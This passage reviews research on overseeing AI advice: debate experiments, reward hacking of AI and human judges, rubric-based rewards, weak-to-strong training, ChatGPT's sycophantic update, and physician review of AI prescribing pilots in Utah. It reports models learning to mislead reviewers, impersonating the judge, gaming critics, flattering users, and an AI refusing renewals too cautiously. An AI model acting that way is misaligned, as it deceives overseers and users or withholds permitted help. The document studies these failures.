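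Carro and colleagues also claim that what people learned from a debate carried over to related questions. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger planes had never existed might read a debate about US policy on them in the 1970s, then answer a question about a crash in 2000. People were right 50.6 percent of the time before the debate and 58.4 percent afterwards. The increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests), and the 95 percent interval for the later figure, 49 to 67 percent, includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues base their claim on the similarity between 58.4 percent and the 57.6 percent for people who answered the debated question itself, but two imprecise figures can be close by chance. If the benefit doesn't carry over, an overseer would need a separate debate for every doubtful claim in an answer.

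Combining several judges helped people more than it helped the AI models. A majority vote of people who had read the same debate was right 63 percent of the time, up from 43 percent for a vote taken before the debate. Discussing the debate with each other added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

Discussion among AI judges could make their verdicts worse. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority switched to the majority view 17 percent of the time when they were right and 9 percent of the time when they were wrong. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they switched 11 percent of the time when right and 28 percent when wrong, so discussion tended to favour the truth. If a company asked seven copies of one model to assess a recommendation, they might move toward agreement, but without an answer key the company couldn't tell whether the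 judges who switched had been right or wrong.

### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with an answer key, because researchers couldn't otherwise count the right answers. This is the main limitation of the research on debate for anyone who wants to apply it to advice. The experiments measure whether debate helps judges recognise a true statement, a correct piece of code or the right answer about a story, but not whether it helps anyone decide what matters most or what to do.

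This limitation is hard to avoid because, as Carro and colleagues explain, the subjects people feel strongly about, such as divisive political questions, often have no agreed answer. An experimenter could show that a debate changed people's minds about such a question, but not that it improved their judgment. COVID-19 was a useful subject for Rahman and colleagues because people had strong opinions about it and journal articles could still settle many of the claims. People also had strong opinions about whether governments should have closed schools, but no article could have answered that question.

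Carro and several of the same colleagues had tried subjective questions a year earlier, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They used 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also some contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models for their views several times and kept only the questions on which every model gave the same answer when the wording changed. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Because the questions had no right answers, the researchers measured which side persuaded the judge.

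Models won more often when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own preferences could also explain the result. In debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. If it usually shared the debaters' views, the debaters would win more often when defending those views, even if their arguments made no difference. A separate AI also compared individual arguments and rated the ones that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant, which counts against the idea that models argue better when they believe what they're saying.

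The experiment did reveal one clear fault in the judge: when the debaters took turns, it usually favoured the one who spoke second. The order of speaking can't change which side of a moral dilemma is better, so this can be identified as a mistake without an answer key. An experimenter can also reword the question or change the debaters' names, and count how often the verdict changes. Like the consistency checks on forecasts, these tests can show that a judge is unreliable but not that the judge is right.

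The models also adjusted to their audience. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with the model's own view and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they switched much less often when they had no description of the judge. In a debate this is only a tactic, but someone asking a chatbot for advice usually wants its best judgment, and she may already have told it a lot about her own opinions.

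When an AI makes an evaluative claim, such as a recommendation, debate should help with the parts that depend on facts. The patient with the sore knee could look up who took part in the Finnish trial, for example. Debate will probably help her less with the last step, from the evidence to a decision, because by then she and both AIs may know the same facts. That is closer to the tasks where Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate over letting the judge answer alone. The prediction about the last step is a guess based on subjects like mathematics and logic, and no experiment here tested it with human judges.

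Debate might also help with the last step. One AI might ask whether the patient has to climb stairs at work, which she hadn't thought to mention, and she might then make a decision that suits her better. Accuracy wouldn't capture that benefit if it were measured against a single answer key for all patients.

### Questions that experts can settle

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can answer and laypeople can't, which would bring experiments closer to real advice. Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this in 2021, and researchers call it sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of a non-expert and an expert. The non-expert tries to get a reliable answer with the AI's help, and researchers compare it with the expert's answer to see whether the non-expert succeeded. Recchia and colleagues took this approach with questions about law and surgery, and experts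 checked the answers.

Using a judge who lacks expertise is more realistic than hiding a story from the judge. A patient who asks about an operation lacks years of training rather than a single paragraph that would settle the matter, and she may not know which facts are important or how a surgeon would interpret them. These experiments can therefore show whether debate makes up for missing expertise as well as missing information. They can also include some questions that take judgment, such as which of two treatments suits a particular patient, as long as experts agree on the answer.

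But the need for agreement, like the filtering of *FindTheFlaws*, excludes many of the questions an overseer would most want help with.

The experts may be wrong as well. If they are wrong on 10 percent of the questions, a judge who is always right will score 90 percent, while one who shares all their mistakes will score 100. If experimenters had written their surgery questions before evidence built up against trimming torn menisci, their answer key might have recommended the operation for the woman with the sore knee. A debate that persuaded people to put off surgery would have looked like a failure. Errors in the key matter most for hard-to-supervise tasks, where asking more experts wouldn't correct them.

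Carro and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem. They based their true and false statements on sources such as NASA, but no specialists checked the statements. One of the true statements reports a consultancy firm's estimate that there will be 2,000 to 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030. The firm did make the estimate, but a judge who doubts the estimate might reasonably hesitate over the statement.

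Experimenters could learn more by keeping some of the disputed questions. They might ask ten surgeons to answer each question separately, then have laypeople judge AI debates about them. If debate moved laypeople closer to the surgeons' answer only when all ten agreed, that would be a reason to expect little from it on more contested advice. If it still worked when eight of the ten agreed, that would be a reason for more optimism. But when the surgeons split six to four, a layperson who sides with the four may be right, and the experimenters would have to count her as wrong.

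## Training models on judgments that cannot be checked

In the debate experiments, a judge's mistakes only lowered the judge's score, but in training the model learns from them. Random errors mostly slow the learning, but if a judge consistently accepts one kind of wrong answer, training will make that kind more common.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The judge accepts those 60, along with four wrong answers that quote an invented statistic, and rejects the other 36. It has judged 96 of the 100 answers correctly. The model can now increase its reward by learning the subject or by putting an invented statistic into every answer the judge would otherwise reject. If it learns to do the second, the judge will accept all 100 answers, and the reward will rise from 64 to 100. The model will still have only 60 right answers, so the judge will be right about only 60.

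A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. For the same reason, Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes in AI-written research to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues that shows the general pattern. They trained models to score well on a reward model, which imitates human ratings. Past a certain point, more training lowered the models' scores from a second reward model that stood in for the truth.

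### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in human reviewers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They ran two versions of the story model's training, with different reward models. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after the training.

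| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained story model invented evidence that reviewers found more convincing, and some wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote for them.

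Bugs may explain much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the reward model was never given the story the questions were about. The model in training was given only the first part, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can teach little except how to sound right. When they re-ran one of the three versions with a newer model and the whole stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, which had been given truncated versions of about a third of its problems.

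Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute how much of the effect this experiment measured. The original study's first author told them that the missing information was part of the design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

The flawed setup may resemble training on advice more than the corrected one does, though only by analogy, because a contractor who rates advice about a knee she can't examine also lacks most of the relevant information. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing information again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

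### Adding a critic to the training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers had the correct answers, but in the main experiment they used them only for measurement.

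In the version without a critic, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which saw the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against. One model learned both roles, but users would see only the solver's first answer.

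Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent without the critic and 74.7 percent with it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's rewards and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). This figure is imprecise because it is a ratio of two small differences and the 77.3 percent comes from a single training run.

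The results after the peak probably matter more than the two extra points. Without the critic, the judge became steadily less reliable as training went on, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Someone training a model to give advice would have no correct answers to show when accuracy had peaked, so a method that doesn't need to be stopped at the right moment would be more useful to them.

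Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions side by side, as human raters do in RLHF, and the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster.

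The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in early experiments that allowed critiques of any length. Long critiques won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and even then the critic used bold type and capital letters to announce catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to hacking the judge by default, unless something restrains the debaters. They also acknowledge that a word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. That might matter more for advice than for mathematics, since 100 words is plenty to point out a wrong step in a calculation but may not be enough to explain why a trial doesn't apply to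 a particular patient.

A side experiment used the correct answers as the critic's training signal. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. So a critic that recognises a mistake may still fail to get the judge to act on it.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less favourable result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse during training. The problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them before training, which Kenton and colleagues see as a key difference. Because the two experiments had different results, it is too early to say that a critic generally keeps a judge's decisions reliable.

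Both experiments used mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whatever the judge thinks. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether the benefit extends to tasks where nobody can verify the answer, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one in those tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That would catch tricks that work only on weaker judges, but not mistakes that both judges make.

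### Splitting a judgment into criteria

Another approach is to replace the overall verdict with a list of smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had an AI model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science. Each criterion has a weight, from 1.0 for an essential point to 0.3 for an optional one. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. Here is how an invented rubric might score two answers to the woman with the sore knee:

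| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that a trial found no benefit over a sham operation | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends physiotherapy first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks whether the knee locks | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says when to go back to the surgeon | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.63** | **0.63** |

The judge's task is now much easier, since three of the four criteria only require checking whether something is in the answer. But Answer B leaves out the most important fact and still gets the same reward as Answer A. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness in adding up scores for separate criteria: a model can learn to skip a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked best.

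The gains were substantial. Compared with training on an AI judge's plain ratings from 1 to 10, the best rubric method improved scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, the benchmark for medical chatbots, and 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test. (Both are relative improvements.) A smaller experiment shows where the gains came from:

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
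|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer to compare with | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. Nobody has a reference answer for contested advice, so the more relevant figure is the 32.0 percent reached with the rubric alone, which is still a real improvement on 23.9 percent.

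HealthBench isn't a fully independent test of this method, though. It also scores answers with rubrics, and in the main results GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and evaluation. A model that had learned which flawed answers GPT-4o-mini accepts would have scored well. The gain on the science test is harder to explain that way, because its questions have fixed answers.

In a later paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, some of the same researchers (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by training models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and having three leading AI models recheck its verdicts. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed at one checkpoint and passed at the next. Early in the medical training, all three stronger judges rejected 39 percent of these new passes, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. With a better judge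 in training, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. GPT-4o-mini's most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

A better judge couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. When the three leading models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, they chose the pre-training model's answer on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more false claims. On seven-point scales, they scored about one point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

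Mahmoud and colleagues think the likely reason is that about 90 percent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. Only 8.6 percent depended on avoiding something or on whether a claim was true. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. (The judges without the rubric were AI models too, so their preference is another judgment and doesn't prove that the answers got worse.)

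*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at random during training, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. It measures success with a stronger AI judge, which it notes "is not ground truth". *RubricArmor* tries to repair defective rubrics before training starts.

Choosing the criteria also takes judgment, and physicians often disagree even about whether an answer meets them. If the knee rubric always gave 0.7 for advising against the operation, it would train the model to take one side on a question where specialists disagree, and no one could tell this from the scores.

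### Learning from a weaker teacher

A developer can train a model on an easier task or with a weaker supervisor, instead of improving the reward for the hard task, and hope that the skill carries over. Burns and colleagues tested the second idea at OpenAI in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The large model would do no better than the small one if it only copied the labels, but it might come close to a large model trained on correct labels if they brought out an ability it already had.

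Leike, one of the researchers, described the results in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The students clearly beat their teachers on a range of standard language tasks with known answers, even when the student's original training had used thousands of times as much computing power. But they barely improved on their teachers at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task he cared about most. He took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will stop working well once models know more than their raters, though he cautioned that people aren't the same as small models.

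One possible explanation is that a student can overrule a label only if it has a reason to think the label is wrong. A student that already understands a sentence can recognise a mistaken label for it. When the labels record preferences, the student may mistake a teacher's consistent quirk for something people like.

Later work suggests that even the gains on preferences can be misleading. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students on one collection of human preferences and tested them on other collections about the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. In one case, the student beat its teacher by 1.5 percentage points on the collection it had trained on but by only 0.5 on another. A different student appeared to recover 1,537 percent of the gap between its teacher and a model trained on the original human labels, but had a negative transfer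 score on a new collection. A percentage that large is possible only when the gap is tiny, so readers need to know the size of the gap to judge the share recovered.

Le and colleagues improved transfer by keeping the student's internal representations close to what they had been before training. This raised one student's advantage over its teacher on an unfamiliar collection from 0.6 to 4.4 points, although some other students still did worse than their teachers. Perfect transfer may not be the right goal, because the collections came from different raters with different instructions. A student that fails on a new collection may have learned its own raters' preferences correctly.

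Preferences also differ from one user to the next. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles to each request and tested whether reward models could pick the one that suited a particular user's preferences. The best of 24 reward models picked correctly 49 percent of the time.

### Which story is better written?

Reward models can score 95 percent on tests in which one answer contains a factual error, breaks an instruction or is unsafe. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them without such clues. It used 1,800 pairs of stories, poems, advertisements and other texts, excluding any with serious errors and aiming for similar lengths within each pair. At least two of three trained annotators had to prefer the same text for its creativity, style or emotional effect.

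Standard reward models chose that text 52.7 percent of the time and general-purpose AI judges 53.9 percent, little better than chance. The paper contrasts this with 81.8 percent for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, but that score comes from a single model on the English texts. The three models of this kind averaged about 65 percent across English and Chinese, and one scored barely 50 percent in Chinese.

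*LitBench* (2025), which also covers creative writing, casts more doubt on written reasoning as the remedy, because it found that reasoning made reward models less accurate. Training on readers' preferences for creative writing did help, and models trained this way beat general-purpose judges. *UniCreative* (2026) reports that a specialised reward model agreed with the preferred choice 80.7 percent of the time, against 73.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

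Models can learn a group's taste in writing fairly well from examples of it, but they don't seem to pick it up reliably from general training on what people prefer. A developer who wants a model to share certain readers' taste can train it on some of their choices and test it on others, though the model will probably learn their mistakes too.

### Does skill carry over to what nobody can score?

Optimists expect models' judgment to improve along with their other skills. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the view that training on a growing range of mostly checkable tasks will generalise to other kinds of work. The view has some merit. Most of the advice about the knee depends on reading a trial correctly and reasoning about it, and a model that learned to do both on questions with known answers would presumably give better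 advice. Models have also become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as ordinary writing. The models that Gunjal and colleagues trained with rubrics improved on multiple-choice science questions, so skill can transfer from judged tasks to checkable ones, although the optimists need it to transfer in the other direction.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is a poor example, because people can judge it well enough to train a model on it directly. Their main objection is that developers would lack evidence that a skill learned on tasks they can score carries over to tasks they can't. Suppose a developer wants a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another AI is honest. Nobody can score such designs reliably, so the developer trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to score. The model may learn a great deal about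 honesty this way. But if the existing tests all miss some form of dishonesty, the model could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss it. The developer can't measure whether the skill carried over without a way to score the designs.

Models may also learn tricks for fooling the judge that carry over to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of mathematics problems used in training to a fifth, the model trained on correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while models trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of their reward. The researchers' explanation is that such tricks work on almost any question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If that is right, even a few badly judged examples could teach a model habits that it then uses everywhere.

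According to Bowkis and colleagues, the optimists' case could be made testable by either a theory of how models generalise that is good enough to predict the result without measuring it, or a better way to score the hard task itself. In the meantime, researchers can measure transfer to tasks that take judgment but still have an answer key, and assume that the results extend to tasks without one. The experiment by Burns and colleagues gives reason to doubt that assumption. Leike says that anyone who had seen only the results on language tasks would have expected the method to work much better on preferences than it did. The researchers discovered the shortfall because they had people's actual preferences to compare with.

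## Overseeing AI advice in actual use

A developer who can't score a model's advice before release gets more information once people start using it. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, return or stop using the model, and sometimes act on its advice. Much of this information is easy to collect, but it's harder to say what it measures.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version had become too eager to please. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

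OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, though it calls this an early assessment.

OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. The update did well on standard tests too, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this "was the wrong call." User approval had helped to train the model, so checking whether users approved of it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

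The testers were right, although they had only their own judgment to set against several favourable measurements. This is one case, and we don't know how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts even when user tests look good.

### Advice after an argument

Experiments on flattery suggest that the problem isn't specific to one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49 percent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's members had judged the poster to be in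 the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI over eight turns. Half got a model that endorsed their actions, and half got one that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing model were about one point more convinced they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

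In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes, and the effects on their judgment were larger. Some read a reply labelled as written by a person, and others read the same reply labelled as written by an AI. They thought less of the reply when they believed an AI had written it, but flattery influenced them just as much under either label.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as agreement. So we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from the other model's disapproval. Nobody but the participants had judged the real conflicts, so some of those who felt vindicated may have been right. The main results are the intentions people reported immediately afterwards, which may differ from what they did.

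The ratings are the most useful result for oversight. People tended to prefer the model that agreed with them, even in the imagined disputes, where the Reddit verdict went against them. If a company trains a model on such ratings, the model can easily hack the reward by agreeing with users.

### Ratings given before the consequences

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million of real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might weaken the user's own judgment. The user might end up with false beliefs, let the AI make their moral judgments, or let the AI take over decisions and actions that depend on the user's values. In the third case, for example, a user might repeatedly ask what to text a romantic partner and send the AI's words unchanged.

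Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about health, but under 1 percent of those about software development. This roughly fits the idea that evaluative advice is the riskiest kind, but the definitions also contribute to the pattern, since people rarely ask for moral judgments when working on software.

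The researchers also classified another 500,000 or so conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three types received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me".

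So ratings seem to reflect harm mainly when the user has noticed it. This is partly true by definition, because expressions of regret were among the classifier's criteria. Most people who regret taking advice probably never return to the conversation to say so. The classifier found signs that a user had acted against their own values in only 0.018 percent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, and Sharma and colleagues treat such figures as a lower bound.

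Training doesn't have to use users' preferences directly. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the answers this model scored highest didn't much change how often Claude did so. The reward model had learned to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the users' bias but didn't correct the behaviour.

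### What outside raters notice

One might expect someone with no stake in a conflict to notice flattery more easily. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. It answered each post once with no particular role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The "friend" more often agreed with the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame, while the "therapist" did more to suggest other ways of seeing it.

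The researchers showed 94 members of the public one post each, with its three answers. These raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 4, giving the friend's answers an average of 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, which is practically the same. They also looked for specific behaviours, including taking the writer's side. Two clinically trained annotators had agreed on 30 instances of side-taking, and a majority of the public raters spotted 18 of them.

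These raters didn't clearly prefer the more agreeable answers, unlike the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. One reason may be that they were reading about strangers' problems. Another is that the answers differed less, since the friend endorsed the writer's interpretation only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Either way, a company could not have learned from helpfulness ratings that the two versions gave different advice.

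The clinical standard is itself uncertain. The two annotators' agreement about endorsement had a kappa of only 0.40 (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.64), and psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed about similar replies. Identifying an answer as endorsement also doesn't settle whether it was a fault, because someone who has been treated badly may need an answer that takes their side.

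Even so, a company can track how often its model takes the user's side. It could do this cheaply, since two AI judges matched the annotators' average ratings of endorsement fairly well, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. A sudden rise after an update would be a reason to look more closely. OpenAI lacked this kind of measurement in April 2025.

### Waiting for the results

Outcomes can reveal errors that users and raters miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them detect cancers. In the other group, each scan had the usual two readings without AI.

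Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did so without causing more false alarms. To calculate those percentages, the researchers had to count the cancers that screening had missed, which meant waiting up to two years for them to appear. The first women joined in April 2021 and the results came out in January 2026. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that, in an earlier analysis, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

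The trial had to be so large because missed cancers are rare. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women in groups of roughly 53,000. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. But the researchers mainly wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent with AI, and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval was an 18 percent increase.

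Judging an AI by its results works for mammography because missed cancers usually show up eventually and doctors agree that missing one is bad.

### Trials of advice

People act on AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. To find out whether the advice helped them, researchers would have to follow them for longer and compare them with similar people who received different advice or none.

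Some randomised trials follow AI users over time, but they test something broader than the quality of advice. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a chatbot-based well-being app that suggests coping strategies to US college students. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers asked some participants to stop using AI assistants, sent everyone eleven daily surveys, and followed up two weeks after the main study ended. These periods are long enough to detect a change in mood or social life, but too short to show whether someone was right to change careers or take out a mortgage.

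A trial of career advice might also need a lot of people. Suppose a company tests whether its new chatbot gives better career advice than the old one by asking people a year later how satisfied they are with their work. Suppose also that following the new chatbot's advice instead of the old one's raises satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, a small but worthwhile gain. If the two chatbots always gave different advice and everyone followed it, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain.

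But the two chatbots might give the same advice to four people out of five, and only half of the others might follow the advice they get. The average gain would then be 0.02 standard deviations, and the company would need about 39,000 people in each group. It could instead put each person's question to both chatbots and enroll only the people who would get different advice. Their average gain would be 0.1 standard deviations, so about 1,600 people in each group would be enough.

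A company with millions of users could find that many volunteers, but it would still have to wait a year and choose what to measure. One chatbot might leave people better paid and the other might leave them with more time for their children. The trial could measure both effects accurately without showing which chatbot gave the better advice.

### Doctors who check an AI's prescriptions

A professional can review advice much sooner than a trial can produce results. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) describes three stages of review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a sample each week.

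The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using the exemption for any service outside its approved proposal, and from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

The early stages can rule out frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 percent, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. After 500 patients without a serious error, that upper limit falls to 0.6 percent. The physician then relies on weekly samples to detect changes. If 1 percent of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, the chance of a sample including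 a wrong one would be only 18 percent in a given week, but 87 percent over ten weeks.

In an older pilot in Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The first stage covers 250 patients, with physicians reviewing each decision in real time, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of those cases.

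When the first physician didn't approve a recommended renewal, a second one looked at it, and counting either physician's approval raised agreement from 91 to 97 percent. But a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can only raise the figure. If a second physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, some of those might have failed. The physicians also worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review, which should be more informative. (In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension.)

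Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well be the right change, given how often the physicians found the system too cautious. But the reviews so far only cover the system before the change. A company that changes its AI substantially should probably go back to an earlier stage of review, at least for the kinds of case the change affects.

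### From a short list to open-ended advice

Staged review suits acne prescriptions because the cases resemble one another and there are few possible answers, so results from the first 500 patients are a good guide to the next 500. A physician can quickly judge, by accepted standards, whether a cream suits a patient. A poor choice usually causes irritation or fails to work, and the patient can stop using it. Renewals are even easier to review because a clinician has already chosen the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes them as "routine, guideline-based".

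ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions another new Utah pilot, in which AI has the less routine task of producing care plans for pelvic floor therapy. A care plan presumably leaves more room for reasonable therapists to disagree than a choice between creams does, so one reviewer's agreement would be weaker evidence that the plan is good.

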